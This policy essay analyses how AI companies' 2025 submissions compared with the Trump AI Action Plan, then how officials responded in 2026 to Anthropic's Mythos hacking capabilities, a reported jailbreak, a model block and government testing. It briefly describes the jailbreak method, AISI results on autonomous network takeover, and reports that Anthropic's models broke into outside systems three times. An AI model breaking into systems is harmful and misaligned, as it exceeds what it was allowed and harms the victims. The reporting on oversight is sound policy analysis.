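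Anthropic gave officials more to worry about when it reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. It also said DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of its questions about such weapons, even clearly malicious ones. Platformer's columnist, whose boyfriend works at Anthropic, said the company had put its safety concerns in the language of national security, and compared this to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter.

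The word "safety" appears three times in OpenAI's submission, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a passage about promoting American companies' interests abroad. Platformer reported that it appeared only once, but the error hardly weakens its point.

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, along with three executive orders. The plan opens by quoting Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The table compares developers' main requests with what the government did. A request counts as granted if policy matched it, whether or not the company was the reason.

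| Policy | What companies asked for | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and permits | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, March 2025: faster permits and much more electricity | Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centres, July 2025 | Mostly granted |
| Federal purchasing | The same three, March 2025: fewer obstacles to selling AI to agencies | The plan promised to remove obstacles, but an order the same day added a political test, July 2025 | Mostly granted |
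| Testing of models | Altman, May 2023: licences. OpenAI, March 2025: voluntary tests only. Anthropic, March 2025: keep the government's testers, and require tests if evidence of danger emerges | Voluntary commitments, July 2023; compulsory reports, October 2023 to January 2025; testing centre renamed but kept, June 2025 | Licences refused, voluntary tests granted |
| Overriding state law | OpenAI and Google, March 2025: yes, for the most advanced models | The Senate removed a moratorium from a bill, July 2025; Trump ordered a legal campaign against state laws, December 2025 | Refused by Congress, partly granted by Trump |
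| Copyright | OpenAI and Google, March 2025: protect training on copyrighted work. Meta, March 2025: do it by executive order | The plan left copyright out; Trump spoke in favour of the companies, July 2025 | Sympathy, but no order |
| Chip exports | Nvidia, January 2025: drop Biden's new rule. Anthropic, March 2025: tighten it, and stop sales of the H20 chip to China | Rule dropped, May 2025; H20 sales stopped in April 2025 and allowed again in July | Mostly what Nvidia wanted |
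| Guarantees and subsidies | OpenAI, March 2025: guarantees, loans and tax credits | Trump's AI adviser ruled out a bailout, November 2025 | Guarantees refused |

### Electricity and government contracts

Anthropic expected that by 2027 training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts of power, roughly what five large nuclear reactors produce. It wanted a national target of 50 more gigawatts for AI by that year. OpenAI proposed special economic zones for AI, with exemptions from federal environmental review. The administration did much of what both companies wanted on permits, though the plan did not set Anthropic's target. In October OpenAI wrote to OSTP again, welcoming the plan and the Department of Energy's recent move to simplify state-by-state processes that were slowing construction.

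The companies deserve little credit for this, because they were asking for something Trump had already promised. He had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, seven weeks before they wrote, and Anthropic's submission praised him for making energy a "Day 1 priority".

OpenAI complained that a cloud product took 12 to 18 months to pass the government's security checks, compared with one to three months in the private sector. Anthropic wanted officials to find every task in which federal employees handle text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to it. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published the day the plan was released, said that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's March submission, and listed several on federal adoption of AI.

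The list somewhat overstated the agreement between the two sides. One item was a request OSTP published in the Federal Register that September, asking the public to help find federal rules that impede AI anywhere in the United States. In March, Anthropic had asked only for an effort to remove barriers to federal agencies' own use of AI. A company that wants to seem influential and stay on good terms with the White House also has reason to point out where the two agree.

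The companies did not get everything they wanted, even as suppliers to the government. Google had asked agencies not to create special purchasing requirements just because a product contained AI, but one of the July orders, on "woke AI", told agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Google had also asked the government to use its immigration powers to help companies recruit AI experts. In September, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers.

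### State laws

OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily let federal officials test their models in return for protection from legal liability, including from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Its example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier. It also counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year, though most state bills never become law. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override the states.

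Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. The moratorium had been the top priority for big technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and two of the president's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, had supported it. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reported that its opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The vote was the industry's clearest defeat in these years and came three weeks before the plan.

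But opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who led the push for it, had agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws. When that deal collapsed during the voting, he voted to remove the moratorium too. Developers were also divided. Anthropic thought a ten-year moratorium was "too blunt an instrument", and said it would keep opposing limits on state safety laws if the federal government failed to act.

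The administration then did what it could without Congress. In the plan, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend some federal money. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and New York enacted the RAISE Act about a week later. Because the order had not settled the matter, the industry's super PACs were still campaigning for a single national framework in the 2026 midterms.

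OpenAI and Google defended preemption by arguing that different rules in every state would slow American companies down, and OpenAI added that China would benefit. Neither defended it by saying that AI was safe. An official could accept their argument and still think the danger was serious, provided that federal rules replaced the state ones. But OpenAI wanted the federal arrangement to be "purely voluntary". If Congress had agreed, officials would have had fewer ways to find out about a dangerous model, however worried they were.

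### Copyright

OpenAI's most alarming claim was about copyright. The American principle of fair use allows some use of copyrighted work without permission, and developers say it covers training AI on books and articles. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers can use everything and American ones lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's columnist called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if OpenAI had to pay for its data. OpenAI gave no figures for the cost of licences or for how much worse a model trained only on licensed work would be.

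The measures it wanted were milder than this warning. It asked the government to press other countries not to impose stricter copyright rules on American companies, to release more public data, and to support the industry in court cases where important principles were at stake. Meta went further and wanted an executive order declaring that training on copyrighted data is fair use.

The AI companies faced well-organised opposition on copyright. More than 400 people from Hollywood, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, signed a submission against weakening it. Platformer expected Trump to side with the technology companies because he often described the entertainment industry and journalists as enemies. When he presented the plan, Trump did say that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it held back AI, but the plan did not mention copyright and the law did not change. More than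 a year later, Mark Zuckerberg was still arguing that American developers were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones in training data and that policy should reduce that disadvantage, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

### Guarantees and subsidies

If officials had believed that AGI was close and that only a lack of money stood in the way, one would expect them to have spent public money on it. In its March submission, OpenAI supported "government offtake and guarantees" for AI infrastructure, meaning that the government would promise to buy computing power or guarantee companies' debts. It also supported tax credits and loans. OpenAI presented these as ideas the administration had already proposed.

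In early November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing, and then withdrew the word. Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other companies would take the place of any that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. His statement is hard to reconcile with the March submission, where guarantees appear in a passage about paying for data centres.

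The administration was more generous when the money would help sell American technology abroad. One of the July orders created a programme to export packages of American AI, and groups of companies with successful proposals could get federal support, according to Mondaq's *US asks for input to shape global AI strategy*. Developers also benefited from the tax breaks and access to government datasets that The Nation described. Still, OpenAI did not get the guarantees even though it had warned of a race to AGI in its submission, which suggests that such warnings had limited influence.

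### Chip exports

Developers agreed that the government should build power stations faster, so its policy on power stations can't show whose advice it took. Its policy on chip exports is more revealing because companies gave officials opposite advice about them.

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which let close allies buy advanced American chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries, and barred sales to China and other adversaries. NVIDIA called the rule "misguided" and argued that the government had been wise in the past not to dictate how companies sold mainstream computers.

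Developers wanted different changes to the rule. OpenAI wanted to keep the three groups of countries, move more countries into the first and abolish the caps on computing power. Google thought the rule might put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies like itself. Anthropic wanted tighter controls. Countries in the middle group could place orders of up to about 1,700 H100 chips, worth around $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this. It also wanted high-risk countries to sign agreements against smuggling before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

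Anthropic most wanted to stop sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier limits. The H20 is relatively weak at the first stage of training a model, but its fast memory makes it good at generating text. The newest training methods require a model to generate a lot of text and learn from it.

In April 2025 the administration stopped H20 sales to China, and for a few weeks Anthropic seemed to be getting what it wanted. In May the administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it in the meantime, which went further than OpenAI had asked. In July it reversed its H20 decision, shortly after Huang met Trump. Nvidia and another chip company, AMD, then agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, in return for a 25%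 share.

Anthropic objected to the July decision, citing recent testimony by Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and a senior colleague that the Chinese company Huawei was struggling to make enough chips. It added that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory, so H20 sales would relieve a shortage that American policy had created. It also pointed out that the plan called for denying adversaries access to advanced computing.

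The administration described AI as a race for national survival, but it allowed H20 chips to be sold to China. Lutnick said the sales were part of a trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets, and that it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American technology. Nvidia also made the second argument. A similar argument can appeal to someone who expects very powerful AI soon, if they think Chinese companies would otherwise build a rival chip industry. But an official who believed Anthropic's forecast that such AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027 would have had good reason to keep the chips out of China for the two years that mattered most.

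The H20 decision is the best evidence in this period that a company changed policy. The administration adopted a policy, heard from a company that stood to lose billions of dollars, and reversed the policy within about three months. This comes closer to Carpenter's standard for capture than anything else in the table, although the trade talks are a serious alternative explanation. The company sells chips to developers and does not compete with them, and it wanted officials to be less alarmed about what China might do with AI.

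Nvidia also got what it wanted in Congress. Gizmodo's *Nvidia hates the GAIN AI Act* described the company's opposition to that proposal, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence law.

In a smaller dispute over models, Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some model weights, while Meta warned that restricting open models would let Chinese companies set the world's standard. Meta got its way again when the plan encouraged open models, although some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

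### What the public comments show

OSTP received about 10,000 comments on the plan, mostly from individuals. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, analysed the 755 from companies, nonprofits, academics, local governments and other organisations, and compared their main themes with the plan.

| Theme | In the comments | In the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and training | Common | Yes |
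| Data centres and energy | Common | Yes |
| Cooperation between government and industry | Common | Yes |
| Action against "woke AI" | Rare | Yes, as a top priority |
| Copyright | Common, with organisations on both sides | No |
| A federal privacy law | Common | No |
| Limits on high-risk uses of AI | Common | No |

The omissions include requests from industry as well as from others. Google and campaigners both wanted a national privacy law, for example, and did not get one. But organisations that wanted the government to restrict risky uses of AI got less of what they asked for than those that wanted it to build things. The IAPP does not say how many comments raised each theme or who sent them, so its analysis cannot show whether developers did better than other commenters who asked for the same thing.

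The IAPP's analysis also makes the White House seem more original than it was. The IAPP says the plan went beyond commenters' suggestions by promising to speed up permits for data centres, partly through weaker environmental rules. But OpenAI had asked for exactly that, including exclusions from the National Environmental Policy Act. An analysis of common themes can miss a request made by only one or two powerful companies.

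Many other groups wanted the same things as the developers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, compared the submissions and found calls for more energy infrastructure from the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, and from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The think tank also shared Anthropic's worry about chip smuggling. Several groups wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute. Because so many groups made the same requests, it is hard to say that any one of them caused the result.

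In 2026 Sarah Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington wrote a wider study of comments on federal AI policy, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They wanted to know whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical information. They started with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, then removed short comments, mass mailings and attachments, which left 2,664. They used AI models to find the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

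In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, the opposite of what the researchers were looking for. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited laws and government documents more, so some companies may leave the legal argument to them.

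Tran and colleagues fairly conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators through an information advantage. But citations are a poor measure of what a company knows. Anthropic's claim about R1 and biological weapons came from its own tests and had no citation, yet it may have been the most useful sentence in its submission. The "business" category also includes every kind of company, so we can learn little from it about the few that train the leading models. And the study measures what information commenters supplied, not whether officials used it.

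Agencies do seem to use some comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) matched comments with changes to federal rules between 2016 and 2026. They estimate that agencies directly adopted wording from 11% of the comments linked to a rewritten provision and 26% of those linked to a new one. But the law requires agencies to consider comments on formal rules like these, and OSTP had no such duty when it wrote the plan. OpenAI's submission also carried a notice that the government could reuse its contents "without attribution", so OSTP would not have needed to credit OpenAI for any ideas it used.

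### What the comments miss

Public comments contain only what companies are willing to sign and let their competitors read. Altman told Trump by phone that AGI would arrive during his term, and Huang made his case on the H20 in person. Neither conversation produced a document that Tran or the IAPP could count. The administration later confidentially lobbied Meta to submit its models for voluntary review, and the public learned of the request from four unnamed people quoted in The San Juan Daily Star's *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*.

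Companies can also influence policy without making a request, because some officials come from the industry and already know what it thinks about regulation. Sacks was a venture capitalist. Kratsios, who ran OSTP when it published the plan, had been an executive at Scale AI, a company that supplies developers with training data. Another White House adviser on AI, Sriram Krishnan, came from Andreessen Horowitz.

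### Which complaint fits?

The complaint that companies used the promise of powerful AI to win benefits describes what OpenAI asked for better than what it got. OpenAI cited AGI and China when it asked for public support, and it got help with permits and purchasing. But those were its least expensive requests, and the administration already favored them. OpenAI also asked for guarantees, which could have cost taxpayers a great deal, but it didn't get them.

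Google's remark about "disproportionate attention to the risks" gives some support to the other complaint, that companies avoided rules by making officials less worried. But Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule before any of these submissions arrived, and officials did not dismiss the dangers altogether. Anthropic praised the plan for supporting research on controlling AI and for keeping government tests of the most advanced models. Those tests remained voluntary through 2025, but in 2026 the administration began to restrict some models itself.

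Most of the 2025 record is easier to explain if the administration already wanted to build quickly and regulate lightly. The companies knew this and wrote their submissions to match. OpenAI opened its submission with Trump's executive order, and Google quoted Vance's advice to "catch lightning in a bottle". When the administration and the companies agreed but needed Congress, as with the moratorium, they lost. The main exception is the H20 chip, on which the administration changed its mind.

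The companies may still have influenced policy by helping to form the administration's views before it took office. Investors such as Andreessen, who endorsed Trump in July 2024, had by then been arguing against AI regulation for a year. The comments came too late to show how much those arguments had influenced the administration.

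## What made the Trump administration act on AI danger in 2026?

During its first year, the second Trump administration mostly treated warnings about AI as exaggeration or lobbying. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, David Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", and Michael Kratsios complained of a "general atmosphere of fear" in international efforts to govern AI. But by May 2026 the White House was discussing government reviews of new models before release, and in June it forced two of the most advanced models off the market.

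These officials had disagreed with Anthropic, and some were fighting it in court, so their doing what it wanted is better evidence of its influence than if they had already agreed with it. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from defence contracts. Trump told every other agency to stop using its products too, but a court put that wider ban on hold in March.

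The table lists the administration's main steps in 2026 and the evidence officials seem to have had at the time.

| Date | What officials did | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Warned bank chiefs about Anthropic's new model | Mainly Anthropic's briefings |
| 17 April | Met Amodei at the White House | The briefings, and perhaps early government tests |
| Early May | Discussed reviewing models before release | Government tests and reports from users |
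| 2 June | Created a voluntary review process | The same |
| 12 June | Blocked Anthropic's two newest models | A report from Amazon, and possibly their own tests |
| 1 July | Let the models return | Tests by CAISI and the National Security Agency |
| August | Finished a testing framework | Unknown, because they kept it secret |
| 29 September | Signed a voluntary accord with companies | Probably incidents the companies had disclosed |

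### Anthropic's briefings

Before it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on how the model could help both attackers and defenders. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*, it briefed staff at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants. Anthropic's testers had used the model to find software flaws that normally only the world's best hackers could uncover. The company therefore kept Mythos from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Amazon and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems first.

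The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of America's largest banks to an urgent meeting. They wanted the banks to know about the risk from Mythos and similar models and take precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). That Friday, National Economic Council Director Kevin Hassett said on Fox News that there was "definitely a sense of urgency".

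Bessent and Powell were probably relying mainly on Anthropic's claims. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell called their meeting "undoubtedly a reflection" of the company's talks with the government, a reasonable inference from the timing. Bessent and Powell also went a little beyond what Anthropic had published, since none of its examples came from a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser flaw that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. But banks use ordinary browsers and operating systems, and Anthropic said Mythos could find flaws in every major one.

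Vance changed his mind at about the same time. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reported that he became increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos, and told technology executives in an April call, "We all need to work together on this." Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) reported a call with many of the same executives the week before the release, which may be the same call. TheWrap does not say whether Anthropic or government staff gave the briefing, but the information about Mythos must have come largely from Anthropic, which built it.

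### What officials could check

Anthropic had told the White House in March 2025 to expect dramatic advances in hacking within two to four years. Officials could not check that forecast at the time, and they did not make testing compulsory in response. A claim about a finished model is much easier to check. An engineer can give the model some software and, if it reports a flaw, try to exploit the flaw to see whether it is real.

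Government agencies soon began to do this. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relayed a Politico report of 14 April that CAISI was testing how well Mythos could hack. A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government networks, was using the model. CISA, the agency most responsible for civilian cyber defence, had been briefed but had no access. It had also lost more than a third of its staff, so it was poorly placed to do any testing.

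The best public evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. Mythos also took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, an attack that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

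But nobody was defending the simulated network, and Mythos was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. It also failed to complete an attack on a second network, which included industrial control systems. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system, the kind a large bank should have. Officials had good evidence that the model was good at hacking, but not that it could break into the banks whose chiefs Bessent had summoned.

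Some of the strongest evidence came from outside users. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had fixed more security bugs in April using Mythos than in the previous 15 months, according to AEI's *A new AI model just changed the cybersecurity game*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The second figure is Anthropic's own, but Mozilla's programmers had to fix the bugs in their software and would have noticed if Mythos was reporting false ones.

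### Did Anthropic use Mythos to win back the government?

Some officials suspected that Anthropic was exploiting their fear. In Axios's *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one official accused the company of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and added, "They're succeeding." The next day, 17 April, Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. A Trump adviser told Axios that Wiles's job was to hear Amodei out and "determine what is bullsh-t".

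Anthropic had a motive to alarm officials. It had told a court that the ban on government use could cost it billions of dollars, and agencies that wanted Mythos would need a way around the ban. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that by early May the White House was writing guidance that would let agencies get around it.

The blogger Alberto gives the fullest version of this argument in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*. He points out that withholding a model and publicising it are separate decisions, though he does not doubt Anthropic's honesty. By doing both, the company got credit for restraint and a great deal of attention. In a May policy paper, it cited Mythos as a "wake-up call" and asked for tighter export controls and faster government adoption of American AI, both of which would help its business.

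Alberto's best evidence is that OpenAI released a comparable model normally. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, Britain's institute found that GPT-5.5 completed 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks. Mythos completed 68.6%, slightly below the figure in the institute's first report. GPT-5.5 also took over the simulated company network. The security expert Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could use GPT-5.5. He also cited an analysis that found a smaller, cheaper model just as good, although it needed more help from the user.

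These results count against the idea that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but they support the claim that AI had become good at hacking. The institute thought such skills were increasingly a by-product of general improvements in AI, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so officials had reason to expect more models like Mythos. Alberto wrote in June that GPT-5.5 had caused no known security problems, which is mildly reassuring, though hackers rarely announce which tools they used. Mythos also soon pulled ahead of GPT-5.5. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

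Mythos did not end Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In April an administration official said that there was progress with the White House but none with the Pentagon. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one, The Next Web reported. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

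The dispute also makes it more likely that officials believed what Anthropic had told them about Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet it used Mythos while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic was a security risk. Platformer reported that by May the NSA was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Agencies had little reason to undermine the government's legal case by using a product they thought was mostly marketing.

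### A review process that companies could decline

In early May The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal government review of new models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements for CAISI to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. After a suggestion that the government might treat new models "just like an FDA drug", Wiles said the same day that the government would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy".

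By this point, officials were willing to disagree with Anthropic. The company wanted to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120, and the White House opposed this on security grounds. Officials had a specific reason to be more cautious than the company, because unauthorised users had already reached the model through an outside vendor, according to a Bloomberg report that TheWrap cites. The White House also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers, which Anthropic denied.

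Bessent thought the government was moving too slowly. He clashed with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, over the risk to banks and infrastructure, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). On 21 May the White House again delayed an executive order on the subject, after inviting executives to the signing. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of it. He signed a nearly identical version on 2 June.

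The main change between the May draft and the signed order was how long the government could examine a model before the developer shared it with other partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says the draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allowed up to 30. Under Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models qualify for review, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers choose whether to take part, and the order says nothing in that part of it authorises compulsory licensing.

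The review process covers only hacking, while the compulsory tests that Amodei proposed eight days later would also have covered other dangers, such as biological weapons. Officials had heard warnings about some of these dangers since 2023, but in 2026 they acted on the one they could see a model demonstrate. Waiting for a demonstration is a sensible way to avoid being misled by forecasts, but it could also leave a government late to respond to a danger that is hard to demonstrate safely, such as a model helping someone make a virus.

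Mythos was one of several changes. Sacks had left his job as Trump's AI adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, another opponent of heavy regulation, was about to leave the White House. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described influence passing to people like Bessent, who had the banks' trust and had persuaded Wiles to take the threat to finance seriously. Public worry about AI's effects on jobs, privacy and mental health had also spread to both parties. These changes help explain why officials were more receptive to Anthropic's warnings than before, but not why the order was about hacking.

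### Amazon's report and the June block

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its newest models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, so Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. When Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night, Lutnick told him this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

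The warning came from Amazon, whose staff had found a jailbreak for the models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with Bessent. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and stood to lose if Anthropic's models were withdrawn, which made the warning more credible. But Amazon also develops its own models, so its interests were mixed.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said the jailbreak technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. It added that the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, and that GPT-5.5 could find similar ones without a jailbreak. It also said that American and British government testers, among others, had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards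 before its launch, and none had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic was defending its own product, but independent cybersecurity experts wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness.

An American official told Axios that the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent" that it needed to address the issue, so it is unclear whether the tests came before or after Lutnick's letter. If they came after, officials shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users because of one company's report. Either way, models with the same weakness stayed on sale. On the public evidence, the shutdown is the best example from 2026 of officials reacting more strongly than the facts warranted.

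Anthropic's earlier warnings may have contributed to the overreaction. Yann LeCun, who had by then left Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes LeCun and cites the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who thought Anthropic had invited controls but called the government's action a significant escalation. If LeCun was right, Anthropic went nearly three weeks without its best products because it had frightened officials. The block shows how risky it would be for a company to try to gain from fear, though one might still try and misjudge the result.

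Officials relied more on tests when they decided whether to lift the block. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, so the company made further changes, and the models returned on 1 July. OpenAI had to hold back GPT-5.6 during the dispute and released it on 9 July after working closely with the government.

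The process was officially voluntary, but companies could now see what might happen if they displeased officials. The Brennan Center pointed out that the Commerce Department had used its power over exports to block the models, although Trump's order gave it only a consultative role in designing the tests. In July two people told CNBC that the government was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House still called participation voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

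### A secret framework and a "hoax"

On 4 August officials went through a draft of the testing framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies. CBS News reported that they finished it that month but had still not published it by 10 September. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules." National security may justify hiding the details of a hacking test. But outside researchers did not know what the government would ask of the companies, so only the companies could tell officials whether the rules made sense.

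By then officials had incidents to consider as well as tests. OpenAI had confirmed the July attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic later admitted that its own models had broken into outside systems three times. Officials again learned much of this from the developers, but the admissions were embarrassing, and at least one victim was an outside company that could check what the developers said.

Trump responded inconsistently. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed the White House accord with leading companies and asked them for "tremendous self-policing". His administration did not say how it would monitor the companies. In early December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, which made the accord more concrete.

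Reuters reported that in early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These statements can be reconciled, since someone can believe that AI is good at hacking, think that talk of extinction is nonsense, and want companies to fix the problem without new laws. Trump's June order fits that position fairly well, but the block on Anthropic's models fits it poorly, because forcing products off the market is a very strong form of regulation. Trump may also have had no settled view and adapted to each audience. None of these remarks included evidence about AI, so they don't show which warnings he believed.

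### Who the government's testers answer to

CAISI's tests were the administration's main alternative to taking a company's word, but the centre was small and unstable. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April, while the centre was testing Mythos, the administration hired a new director and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

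In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings, and asked them to allow publication where possible (Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He noted that the centre had published evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, including security flaws in its models. Outsiders could examine that work, but not the tests that kept Anthropic's models off the market until July.

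In October a White House official said that three senior staff of the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials described a similar but informal arrangement to the Associated Press. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The Associated Press did not identify any result that officials had changed, but it would be hard for outsiders to detect a change without published tests.

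The pressure could also go the other way. Officials angry with Anthropic might welcome a finding that its safeguards were weak, just as officials who wanted faster growth might welcome a finding that a model was safe. Kratsios had complained about an atmosphere of fear before he got a role in managing the testers. Trump also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, had joined that council after leaving his White House job.
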